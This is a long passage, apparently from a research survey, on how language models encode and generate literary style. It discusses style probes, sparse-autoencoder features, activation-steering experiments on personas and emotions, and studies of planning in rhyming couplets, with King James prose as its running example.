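d(X) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − c‖

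If style affects the vectors, a group of texts in many styles should be more spread out than a group in one style. This was true for all twelve models, in both French and English, when the texts covered many topics. Among the bus stories, which all have the same content, eight of the twelve models gave the expected result in French, but in English six gave a significant result in the opposite direction. Variety of topic affected the spread more than variety of style in nine models for French and eleven for English.

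The design suits the question better than the measurements do. The researchers first reduced the vectors to two dimensions, which distorts distances. The English prompt for rewriting the bus stories limited them to under 30 words, so length changed along with style. Embedding models also don't generate text, and developers often train them to place texts on the same subject close together. That training would make style look weaker than it is in a model that has to choose between "cometh" and "comes".

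Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, dealt with the problem by leaving one novel by each author out of training. They fine-tuned several models to name the author or genre of single sentences of 20 to 50 words, using 81 novels by 27 authors and 30 novels in five genres. The two largest models, Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, named the right author more than half the time overall, but about 24% of the time on the held-out novels, roughly six and a half times the rate of guessing. Some of what the models learned was therefore specific to particular books, but some carried over to an unseen novel by the same author.

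Names made little difference to that second part. When Hicke and Mimno masked proper nouns in the unseen novels, accuracy fell by about 9% on average for Llama and 4% for Flan-T5. Removing capitals and punctuation made authors slightly harder to identify and hardly affected genres. Masking common function words, such as "the" and "of", reduced accuracy much more, but masking an equal number of random words reduced it at least as much, so the signal is not only in the function words that traditional studies of authorship count.

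Shuffling the words also severely hurt performance, and Flan-T5 XL did worse than a simple classifier that ignores word order. This result and that of Sarfati and colleagues can both be true because the tests differ. Hicke and Mimno trained their models on normal sentences and tested them on scrambled ones, so the drop shows that the models had come to rely on word order. Sarfati and colleagues appear to have trained their probes on scrambled text, which shows that the words alone were enough to separate two books. To write biblical prose, a model needs both the right words and the right order.

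Hicke and Mimno also prompted the base version of Llama-3 8B, without any fine-tuning, to name the author of each sentence. It was correct for 33% of the sentences in the authorship collection and 88% of those by Dickens. They attribute this to memorised books, because they assume a base model is unlikely to have a stylistic profile of every author in the collection. That assumption is reasonable for Marie Corelli, a once-popular Victorian novelist whom the model identified 1.3% of the time. It is less safe for Dickens, because a model trained on many parodies and discussions of his work could well connect his name with his style. Accuracy rose with the length of an author's Wikipedia page, as expected whether the model had memorised the books or learned the styles. A style request depends on the same connection between name and style, but in reverse, because the model is given the name and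 must produce the prose.

Memorisation is less likely to explain the genre results. Given a list of the five genres, the base Llama picked the right one for 57% of sentences, and Flan-T5 XL picked it for 44% even though it could name almost none of the authors.

### Directions for single qualities

Researchers looked for simpler qualities of style before they probed for individual authors. In 2023 work cited by Sarfati and colleagues, Qing Lyu and colleagues found directions for formality and lexical complexity in a pretrained model's activations. A simple way to get a formality direction is to subtract the average activation for informal texts from the average for formal ones. A new text's position along that direction then serves as its formality score.

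*Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) finds directions for style from the variation among a model's own responses, so nobody has to decide in advance which quality to look for. Mallavarapu and Gu sampled 30 responses to one prompt, averaged the activations over each response at the second-to-last layer, and used PCA to find the two directions along which these averages differed most. To interpret each direction, they generated text with the activations pushed towards either end, and a second language model labelled the contrast with a term such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

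Eight people had separately listed the style controls they wanted for each of 20 prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B, 73% of the labels matched something on these lists. Applying PCA to embeddings of the finished texts instead of the model's activations gave 38%, and mostly picked up length and shared vocabulary. The matching was generous, since "cynicism" could count as "sarcasm" and each person listed about four controls per prompt. The comparison also favours the activations, because pushing a response to an extreme makes its style easier to label. Still, this is one of the few studies to examine activations over text the model itself had written, and it suggests that tone can be among the largest differences between the model's responses.

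The result depends on the model. Only 35% of the labels matched in DeepSeek-7B-Chat, because the main directions mostly reflected the structure of the response.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

PCA yields a few broad directions that must be at right angles to one another, and a model may well have thousands of overlapping ones. A sparse autoencoder looks for these. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

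f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first line turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, where σ is typically a function that sets negative values to zero. The second line approximately reconstructs x from those features. The loss penalises reconstruction errors and, through λ, the total strength of the features, so training favours descriptions in which only a few features are active at once.

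For example, the activation at "hath" in a verse might be written as 3.1 times one feature's direction, plus 1.4 times a second's and 0.6 times a third's, with thousands of other features at zero. If the first feature is active on "hath", "doth" and "goeth" in many texts, the second on verbs with a singular subject, and the third on religious writing, a person can interpret the activation from these three features.

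The autoencoder doesn't describe the features it finds, so a language model usually writes each description after examining passages in which the feature is active. To check a description, researchers have a model use it to predict how active the feature will be in other passages, then compare the predictions with the feature's actual activity.

Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such features, has several for archaic English. The closest to the King James example is a feature in a tuned model, labelled "archaic verbs and pronouns". It raises the scores of "verily", "hath", "thy", "doth" and "unto", and lowers those of "really", "mostly" and "getting". It is active on 0.35% of tokens. A feature for "Shakespearean dialogue or phrases" in the tuned version of Llama 3 8B raises the scores of "thy", "thou" and "dost". A rarer, unlabelled feature in tuned Gemma 3 27B raises the scores of old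 spellings such as "certaine", "tyme" and "shew", along with "doth" and "hath".

Other features represent writers as a subject. One that Neuronpedia labels as mentions of famous literary figures strongly promotes "Shakespeare" and, less strongly, "Nietzsche" and "Dickens". A model would need something like this feature to write an essay about Shakespeare, and perhaps to read a request that names him, but the feature would be of little use for writing verse in his style.

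A feature's label can be wrong about what the feature responds to. Neuronpedia gives one late-layer feature in Gemma-2-2B two labels, "direct biblical quotations, especially from Genesis" and "archaic spellings". The words it promotes include "Jefus" and "Chrift", which look like misreadings of the long s in old printed books, so the second label fits them better. The feature is also active on about 2% of tokens in a general collection of text, far more than Genesis could account for. For a feature in Gemma-2-27B, one label describes "thou" followed by a verb, and another describes second-person pronouns in general, including "you" and its Russian equivalent. Another feature has one label about Shakespeare's plays and poems and another about capitalised words such as "And" and "For" at the start of a clause. A feature of either kind could matter for biblical prose, but the effects would differ.

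The lists of promoted words show only a feature's direct effect on the token scores. One feature in an earlier layer of tuned Gemma 3 27B is labelled "archaic pronouns and verb forms", but the top words on its Neuronpedia list are unrelated to archaic English. The feature may affect the output through later layers, or it may only detect archaic text without helping to produce it. A second training run could also divide the same activations into different features.

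None of these entries shows what happens when a user asks for a biblical story. To find out, researchers would need to record which features activate after the request but before the first "unto" appears, then remove them and see whether the style weakens. Work on features in generation has had other aims. *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (2025) adjusts features to move text between closely related styles. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) searches a dictionary of 82,944 features for ones that accompany recurring habits in generated books, and calls this analysis exploratory. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary prompting controlled what a model writes better than sparse autoencoders or any other method they compared.

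Features have worked better for recognising a style. Dugan and colleagues used them to detect machine-written text. On one set of texts unlike those in training, a classifier based on the features of an unmodified Gemma-2-2B ranked a random machine text above a random human one 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the whole model fine-tuned as a detector. A classifier using only features whose labels had passed a strict check scored 88%. On texts like those in training, the fine-tuned detector was better. So a base model's features contain much of the information that distinguishes machine prose from human prose. Other studies that Dugan and colleagues cite found such classifiers no more accurate than ordinary probes, but people can read the features they use.

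### Turning a style vector back into a request

Another way to make style readable is to train a network that outputs only a description of style. In *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 describe the style of 10,000 Reddit posts, then trained a model to score any text on 768 statements, such as "The author is using an emoji." Some statements were about content rather than style, such as one that the author is discussing a television show. The scores behind the system correlated only modestly with human labels (0.34 on average). The correlation was 0.11 for "The author uses Early Modern English", the statement nearest to the King James style.

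Kim and Jurgens started from style requests, so they didn't need to describe existing texts. Each request contained one to ten of their 1,010 style features. They paired the requests with 300,000 questions from Reddit, Stack Exchange and Yahoo Answers, and had three language models write 1.8 million answers. An encoder turned each answer into a style vector. They then trained a small network to convert each vector into 20 artificial tokens, from which an unmodified language model wrote out the original request.

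The recovered requests matched the originals much better than descriptions written by a language model that had read the answer. Those descriptions scored lower than a request drawn at random from the collection. Wording may explain part of this, since a random request at least has the right format, but a prompt designed to match the format also did badly. When Kim and Jurgens used recovered requests to imitate human answers, the style vectors of the imitations were 26% closer to those of the human answers than the baselines' were. Two other style encoders gave the same ranking.

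So a style vector can hold enough detail to reconstruct a usable request. But the vectors came from a separate encoder, a version of Mistral-Nemo trained to give similar vectors to texts by the same author. It processed only the finished answers, and the models that wrote them may have represented the style quite differently. The texts were answers to online questions, and Kim and Jurgens leave open whether the method would work on narrative.

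## What happens when style representations are changed

Steering can show whether a style direction inside the writing model itself affects the prose.

### Adding a direction

The usual way to find a direction for a style is the difference in means at one layer, the same subtraction of average activations that can give a direction for formality:

v = mean of h over styled texts − mean of h over neutral texts

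While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of this steering vector to the activation of each new token at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

A larger α gives a stronger push, and a negative α pushes away from the style.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first rises with archaic wording, and the second with pastoral subjects such as flocks and deserts. King James passages average (5, 4) and modern news reports average (1, 0), so the difference v is (4, 4). The activation is (1, 0) partway through a version of the train story in plain modern prose. Steering with α = 0.5 changes it to (3, 2).

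If the later layers compute the log odds of "unto" against "to" as twice the first number minus 4, the log odds rise from −2 to 2, and the probability of "unto" rises from 12% to 88%. But the second number has risen too, so sheep may also appear on the platform. Modern translations of the same passages would make a better neutral set because they contain the same shepherds. They would average (1, 4), so the vector would be (4, 0). Steering with it gives (3, 0), which is just as archaic but without the sheep. Much of the research on style vectors is about what to subtract.

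### From restaurant reviews to Shakespeare

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) applied this recipe to style in an early paper, *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*. They added their vectors to Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, at layers 18 to 20, where probes had separated styles almost perfectly. To make each vector, they subtracted the average activation for all the other styles in the collection, rather than the average for neutral text. Their anger vector therefore pointed from joyful, sad and other emotional comments towards angry ones.

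The vectors for positive and negative sentiment came from restaurant reviews, so they also steered the model towards writing about food. When the model was steered towards positive sentiment and asked what a typical family's day looked like in 1980, it described a delicious breakfast, a great home-made lunch and a varied dinner.

Konen and colleagues had 18,395 Shakespearean sentences paired with modern translations, so most of the content should have cancelled out. When asked to define happiness, the steered model described a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow" and commends itself to the Lord. The answer is convincingly archaic, but it adds a religious reference that the question did not call for. This is the closest result to a King James request, but it is only an example because the researchers did not score the Shakespearean outputs. They also needed twice as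 much steering strength for Shakespearean prose as for modern prose, presumably because the model's usual style is already modern.

The effect of steering also depended on the question. Steering changed answers to open questions, such as a request to describe a work of art, but had almost no effect on the tone of answers to factual ones, such as who painted the Mona Lisa.

Automatic classifiers scored most of these outputs. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, used human ratings. The researchers steered a variant of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at strengths from 0 to 0.35, this time at every layer. After screening, 190 people rated the texts for each emotion on a scale from 0 to 7.

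| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at strength 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers noticed five of the six emotions. Ratings for joy peaked at 4.63, before the strongest setting. The texts became harder to understand above a strength of about 0.15, and the highest ratings in the table came from settings above that point.

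People also perceived emotions the researchers had not targeted. They saw more disgust and sadness in texts steered towards anger. An automatic classifier mostly missed this effect, and its scores for the other emotions stayed flat or fell. Studies that rely on classifiers may therefore make steering look more precise than it is.

### Separating a writer from the subject

Few collections pair every text with a neutral version, but a language model can write the neutral versions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, did this for individual writers. For each of a user's texts, such as a headline or review, they had GPT-3.5 respond to the same task. They computed the average difference between the activations for the user's texts and for GPT-3.5's, and used that difference to steer Llama-2-7B-chat.

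One user's headlines often contained a colon and the words "Tips for". For an article about teenagers' safety online, the model generated "Set boundaries and rules for internet use" without steering and "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents" with it. When the researchers used a GPT model to remove the colons from the user's old headlines and recomputed the steering vector from the edited versions, the new headline had no colon.

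Zhang and colleagues scored outputs on six tasks by how much their wording overlapped with what the user had actually written. On one such measure, steering's improvement over the unsteered model ranged from 0.2% for abstracts to 25.8% for academic paper titles. Steering also did better than giving the model two retrieved examples of the user's writing, and better than fine-tuning a separate model for each user.

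These gains are not all due to personal style. The unsteered response about internet use is advice rather than a headline, so part of the vector's effect was to make the model write a headline. Subtracting GPT-3.5's writing from the user's also leaves in the vector any habits that most human writers share but GPT-3.5 lacks. Swapping the vectors of two users would show how much of the gain comes from personal style.

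In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) trained a LoRA, a small add-on to a model's weights, on texts in the target style. They ran each passage through the model with and without the add-on and took the difference in activations. Because the passage is the same both times, its content should cancel out. To combine the differences, they kept the eight main directions found by PCA and used an average that is less sensitive to outliers than an ordinary mean.

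Causal-Steer was tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with questions from people who wanted simple explanations. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of the answers at 8.42 out of 10 when the model was steered towards complexity and 2.77 when it was steered towards simplicity. An ordinary difference in means reached 8.00 and 2.85, so Causal-Steer's extra steps changed little on this measure. The difference was bigger among human raters, who compared three methods on 50 questions. They chose Causal-Steer's answer as the best 65% of the time for complexity and 59% for simplicity, against 23% and 26% for the difference in means.

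The choice of tokens had a much larger effect on difficulty. Answers steered towards complexity scored 5.37 instead of 8.00 when the difference in means used only the last token of each text. An average over a passage seems to capture style more reliably than any single token, perhaps because the last token may be a full stop or part of a name.

Even with identical passages, steering answers towards either complexity or formality increased both. The simple answers were also less accurate, scoring 6.85 out of 10 compared with 8.59 for the complex ones. A direction for biblical prose might similarly make the text more solemn, which would suit some versions of the train story better than others.

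### Steering compared with asking

These findings don't show that steering is a better way to get a style than asking for it. The most direct comparison, in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), concerns format. They gave four small tuned models instructions such as to write in lower case, avoid commas or answer in Urdu. They computed the steering vector for each instruction by averaging the difference in activations at the last input token between requests with and without it.

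They also adjusted the strength at each token. If u is the vector scaled to length 1, and z is the average value of h · u for inputs that contain the instruction, they added cu, where

c = z − h · u

In the example with two numbers, let u be (1, 0) and z be 5. An activation of (1, 0) gets a push of 4, but one that the request has already moved to (4, 0) gets a push of only 1, so it is harder to overshoot.

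Without an instruction or steering, the models met the format by chance about 10% of the time. Steering alone raised this to about 30%, and the written instruction alone raised it to between 60% and 90%. Adding steering to the written instruction significantly helped two of the four models.

Steering worked better for controlling length, which varies by degrees. Increasing the strength of a brevity vector made responses from Phi-3, one of the four models, shorter. The vector also helped the model keep to limits of one to five sentences stated in the prompt.

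Other studies compared steering with a plain request only in part, or not at all.

| Study | Quality | Comparison with a plain request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Konen and colleagues | Sentiment | The request had little effect, and steering had more |
| Konen and colleagues | Emotion | The request had a much clearer effect than for sentiment |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Format | The request was two to three times as successful |
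| Wang and colleagues | Toxicity | Steering cut the score from 0.18 to 0.06, and a request left it at 0.19 |
| Wang and colleagues | Complexity, formality | No results for a plain request |
| Zhang and colleagues | Individual writers | None, only retrieved examples and fine-tuning |
| Diallo and colleagues | Emotion | None |

The models in the rows where steering won, Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, are old and follow requests poorly by current standards. Prompting also did better in Wu and colleagues' broader comparison. Steering has a practical advantage when a user wants a precise degree of some quality, or a style that is easier to collect examples of than to describe. For a famous style like that of the King James Bible, steering is more useful for studying the model than for producing text.

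### Three attention heads

Steering usually acts on the residual stream as a whole. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to find the components that put a persona into it. They studied six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist character. Their main models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

1. They asked each model the same questions under prompts that called for the persona and under neutral prompts. They averaged the activations over each response and took the difference in means, not only in the residual stream but also at the input and output of every attention and MLP component.
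2. They compared the direction of this difference from layer to layer. In the residual stream it changed gradually at first, turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant.
3. They steered the output of each component separately under a neutral prompt. Only steering at that attention layer brought out the persona strongly. For hallucination in Qwen, the effective layer was 19.
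4. They measured how much each head in the layer contributed to the persona's direction.

For the last step, let dᵢ be the difference in means that head i adds to the residual stream, and d the difference for the whole attention layer. The head's score is

sᵢ = dᵢ · d

The heads' outputs add up to the layer's output, so the scores add up to the squared length of d. If d = (4, 0) and three heads contribute (3, 1), (1, −2) and (0, 1), their scores are 12, 4 and 0, which add up to 16. The third head changes the activation only in a direction perpendicular to d, so it doesn't contribute to the persona.

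In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues named them Style Modulation Heads. Steering any one of these heads strengthened the persona, although the most effective head varied by persona.

The researchers then tested whether Qwen needs such heads when a prompt asks for a persona. They set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then also in layers 15 and 19. This sharply weakened the persona, but zeroing random heads did not. Coherence and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, held steady. Qwen's ability to follow other instructions also held steady until the researchers zeroed heads in layer 19.

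Removing these heads affected the persona much more than the model's knowledge or its ability to write clearly. But the experiment removed heads from several layers, so it doesn't show that three heads alone control a persona.

Steering only the three heads also damaged the text less than steering the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues measured the average persona score that each method could reach while coherence stayed at or above 80 out of 100. For the humorous persona in Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP and 29.6 for steering it after the attention layer. The researchers both strengthened and suppressed each of the six personas, which gave 12 conditions per model. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 conditions for Qwen and 9 for Llama, where the exceptions were strengthening the evil, sycophantic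 and hallucinating personas.

Two larger models, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (30 billion), had similar heads spread over several layers. In a current chatbot, this function may be spread even more widely.

The name "Style Modulation Heads" is broader than what the experiments tested. The humorous and passionate personas partly concern tone, but an evil assistant gives different advice, and a hallucinating one invents facts. No persona required features of the King James style such as old verb endings, numbered verses or the avoidance of "its". These heads might set a general manner that later layers turn into particular words, and if so, they could also matter for the King James style. It is equally possible that biblical prose depends on other heads, such as those that copy word forms from earlier verses.

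### Neurons that detect literary prose

A neuron that detects a style may make the model less likely to produce it. For example, a neuron that becomes active in long sentences might make a full stop more likely, so removing it would make the sentences longer.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, tested this in GPT-2 Medium, a small base model from 2019. Enkhbayar compared the model's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with those on an imitation by GPT-4. Of 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 responded differently to the two texts. Some of the neurons that best separated the texts responded to short words, and others responded to the boundaries between clauses.

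Enkhbayar then set the 50 most discriminating neurons in one layer to zero while the model continued passages in the story's style. A style score based on surface measures, such as word length and punctuation, rose from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary text may interfere with writing it.

The evidence for this is weak. Removing one neuron or five made the score worse, and only removing larger groups improved it. Strengthening neurons that responded more strongly to Melville also moved the text towards his habits, with shorter words and more commas and semicolons. It is hard to say what such neurons do if removing them and strengthening them both help. The paper used only three prompts, and it gives conflicting figures for the largest difference for any neuron, 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another.

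One of the prompts was the opening of *Bartleby*, and the unaltered model continued it almost exactly as Melville did. GPT-2 had evidently memorised some of the passage, so altering its neurons may have disrupted recall as well as style. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often detecting a style is separate from producing it.

### Why strong steering ruins the text

Any steering method produces text that makes no sense if it is applied too strongly. When Konen and colleagues steered Alpaca too strongly towards sadness, it described an elderly woman with "a sadly sadly sadly sadly" and kept repeating the word.

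The two-number example suggests one reason. Even well-matched texts leave some unrelated difference in the vector, so let v be (4, 0.5) instead of (4, 0). At α = 1, the first number reaches 5 and the probability of "unto" is already 99.8%. Raising α to 4 can add at most about 0.2 percentage points to that probability, but it quadruples the unrelated change. Izawa and colleagues think such noise in the residual stream is the main cause of the damage. The better results from steering three heads fit that explanation but don't prove it.

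A steering vector also pushes in the same direction at every token, even where the style doesn't fit. Suppose it adds 8 to the score of "unto" everywhere, which multiplies the odds by nearly 3,000. If "unto" would be wrong at some point and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing there, the chance rises to 75%. Once the model has written "unto unto", that repetition in its context makes a third "unto" more likely. A written request can avoid this problem because the model combines it with the rest of the text at each token.

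Izawa and colleagues give examples of the collapse in Qwen. They prompted the model to adopt a humorous persona and explain how to recycle household items, and steered it further towards humour as it answered.

| Strength α | Humour score | Coherence score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 |

The response was already funny, so steering could add little humour, but it made the text nonsensical. At α = 2, much of the response was the word "like" repeated. Across all six personas, coherence fell faster when the researchers strengthened a persona than when they suppressed it, probably because extreme personas are further from the model's usual writing.

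GPT-4.1-mini gave these scores. Three people agreed with its coherence judgements in 92% of pairs, although each pair contained one clearly coherent text and one clearly incoherent one.

Most of the damage would not have shown up on standard tests. For all personas except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even when the change was strong enough to make the model's prose incoherent. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so errors can't build up as they can over a page of prose.

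Many studies also report perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the unsteered model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text. Repetition can make perplexity misleadingly low. If the unsteered model gives each repeated "like" a 50% chance, the perplexity of that stretch is only 2, lower than for most sensible prose. Perplexity had no clear relation to coherence in Qwen, though it followed the collapse more closely in Llama.

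IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, detected the problem late because a response can obey a ban on commas and still be nonsense. A count of archaic words would have the same weakness, since a page of "unto unto unto" would get full marks.

### Whether steering and requests use the same pathway

Steering experiments show how a model carries out a written style request only if steering and the request work through the same parts of the network. Otherwise, a steering vector could produce similar text, such as biblical prose, through a mechanism that the model never uses when it follows a written request.

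Some evidence suggests that prompting and steering share a pathway. Izawa and colleagues identified attention heads by comparing responses under different prompts. Steering those heads produced the personas without the prompts, and removing high-scoring heads weakened prompted personas, so the heads are involved in both prompting and steering. However, the researchers removed them both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the heads may matter for reading the persona description, writing in character, or both.

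Stolfo and colleagues took their vectors from the end of the request, before the model had written anything, and these vectors reproduced part of the instruction's effect. Vectors from tuned Gemma 2 models also steered the corresponding base models better than the base models' own vectors did. This agrees with Davidson and colleagues' finding that some base models can perform a task once they have the right signal. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, steering and examples in the prompt both add to the log odds of a persona. They could do so through a shared pathway, or through two separate routes whose effects add up at the output.

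The strongest evidence against a fully shared pathway comes from instructions to avoid a word. Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector for such instructions in the usual way, and it made the forbidden word more likely. The vector apparently captured which word the instruction was about, but not that the model should leave it out. To suppress the word, they had to compute a vector for including it and subtract that. A written ban often works, so it must rely on something the vector left out, perhaps attention to the words of the request or a later step that acts on them. Similarly, a request for King James prose without the word "its" might succeed even if a vector computed from that request made "its" more common.

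Averaging also loses details that vary between prompts. One of Stolfo and colleagues' instructions told the model to end with a particular sentence, which was different for each prompt. Steering worked poorly for this instruction because an average over many prompts cannot contain each sentence. The gap between 30% with steering and 60% to 90% with a written instruction also suggests that one direction at one layer carries only part of a request.

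Prompting and steering probably work in overlapping but not identical ways. A request seems to move activations in directions that steering can imitate, which is enough to change a general quality such as humour or brevity. A request also lets the model apply the instruction differently at each token, or not at all, which a constant vector cannot do. Biblical prose needs both the general change and the token-level adjustment, because a solemn tone may suit the whole story, but "goeth" fits only a singular subject in the present tense.

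## How the style is kept up over a long passage

A long story has to get both the general manner and the exact word forms right thousands of times. Suppose the story of the missed train has reached verse 12, where its third paragraph begins:

> 12 And when the evening was come, the porter lifted up his voice, and said, Behold, the train cometh.
> 13 And the man arose in haste, and left his bread upon the bench.
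> 14 And he entered into the train, and the doors thereof were shut.

At least three things could keep "cometh" and "thereof" from turning into "is coming" and "its". Attention heads can copy from the request, or from a summary of it, several hundred tokens back. They can also copy from the first eleven verses, which already contain "cometh" and "the lights thereof". Finally, the activations may carry information about text the model has not yet written. As it produces "And when the evening was come", they may already indicate that the train is about to arrive. Researchers usually call such information a plan if it also affects the words leading up to the event.

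If the model lost the request, it would still have eleven verses as a sample of the style. If it lost the verses, it would have only the request, as it did at verse 1. Without a plan, it would probably keep the style but might leave the train out of the evening.

### The story so far as a sample

The belief calculation showed how feedback from a model's own output can make a passage settle into one style, but feedback can preserve a slip just as well. A simple formula shows how the influences might combine:

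x′ = r + (1 − r − d)x

Here x is the share of marked words that are archaic in one paragraph, and x′ is the share in the next. The request pulls the share towards fully archaic prose with strength r, and the default register pulls it towards modern prose with strength d. Without these two pulls, each paragraph would repeat the share in the previous one. The share settles at r / (r + d).

With r = 0.2 and d = 0.02, it settles at 91%. If the request's pull, r, fades to 0.02, the settling point falls to 50%. The remaining gap closes by 4% per paragraph, so half of the decline takes about 17 paragraphs. These values are illustrative, but they show why drift can be gradual. The earlier text slows drift but doesn't stop it, because that text reinforces whatever style it has, including one that has begun to slip.

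The direct test would be to delete the request halfway through a long story and see how long the style lasts, but no published study seems to have done this for a literary style. The closest work is on personas. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines what happens when a persona disappears from the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, but remains visible in the conversation. It describes the system prompt as a particularly robust anchor, and argues that without it, whether the persona lasts depends on what happens next in the conversation. Camassa and Shiller's contrary answers showed that enough earlier text in the wrong style can override even an instruction that is still there.

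### Planning a rhyme

A plan is harder to detect, because improvised text can also be coherent. Rhyming couplets are a good test because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and the rest of the line has to lead up to that word sensibly.

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers described the model's activations using sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the wording before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

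The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the injected word. A line about moonlight that had ended in "night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot couplet, the same kind of intervention worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

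In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They made a steering vector from the difference between first lines ending in two sounds, and added it at a single token at the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new sound about as often as it rhymed with the first line without steering. For example, after a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma2 9B wrote a second line about a house "enduring every trick" without steering and "enduring sun and rain" when steered towards "-ain".

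Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply the last word again. It picked a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. The rest of the second line therefore made that rhyme more likely even without the first line, which is a very small-scale example of feedback from text already written.

Changing the end of the first line may also change the model's record of the sound it has to match. A model could look back at that record when needed, without storing a plan at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested this in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. The researchers then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme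 information at the line break, where the replacement switched its rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, but replacing the activation at the rhyme word changed the rhyme.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced how Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters complete a rhyming couplet. The models show little sign of a plan when they start the second line. As the line nears its end, features that detect the approaching ending cause attention heads to copy the rhyme sound from the first line. Replacing that sound changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The 14-billion-parameter model did plan over very short distances, for example by choosing "an" because "accountant" was coming, and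 this ability grew with model size.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that Gemma-2-2B, a small model, planned the carrot couplet. Given the same first line, the model completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step. On programming problems, it planned some tokens and improvised others.

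Models therefore seem to look back at a constraint when it becomes relevant more often than they carry a finished plan forward. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually influenced the choice of word only near the end of the second line. A style request could work similarly. It is already in the context, so a head could use it whenever the story needs a verb, even if the network has no representation of how the sentence will end.

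### From a rhyme to a page

A rhyme is a single constraint at a predictable place a few words away, whereas the ending of a story may be a thousand tokens away and could take many forms. Ma and Rui found that in general text, as opposed to couplets, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

At that distance, it may be better to look for the gist than for exact words. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the gist of the next paragraph from the activations of a tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model at a paragraph break. In one method, they copied the activations into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. In another, they trained a linear map from the activations to a representation that a decoder could turn into text. They used embeddings to compare the results with the real next paragraph.

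| Information available | Similarity to the real paragraph |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 |
| Activations, copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations, through the trained map | 0.55 |
| All the earlier text | 0.82 |

So the activations revealed about as much as five tokens of the paragraph would. In Gemma-2-9B, the information mostly appeared at the break. Average similarity to the next topic was 0.12 just before the break and 0.48 at it. Outlines of the whole response were much harder to recover. The recovered outlines matched the general subject in 61% of cases, but the prompt already reveals much of that, and only 24% shared even minimal detail.

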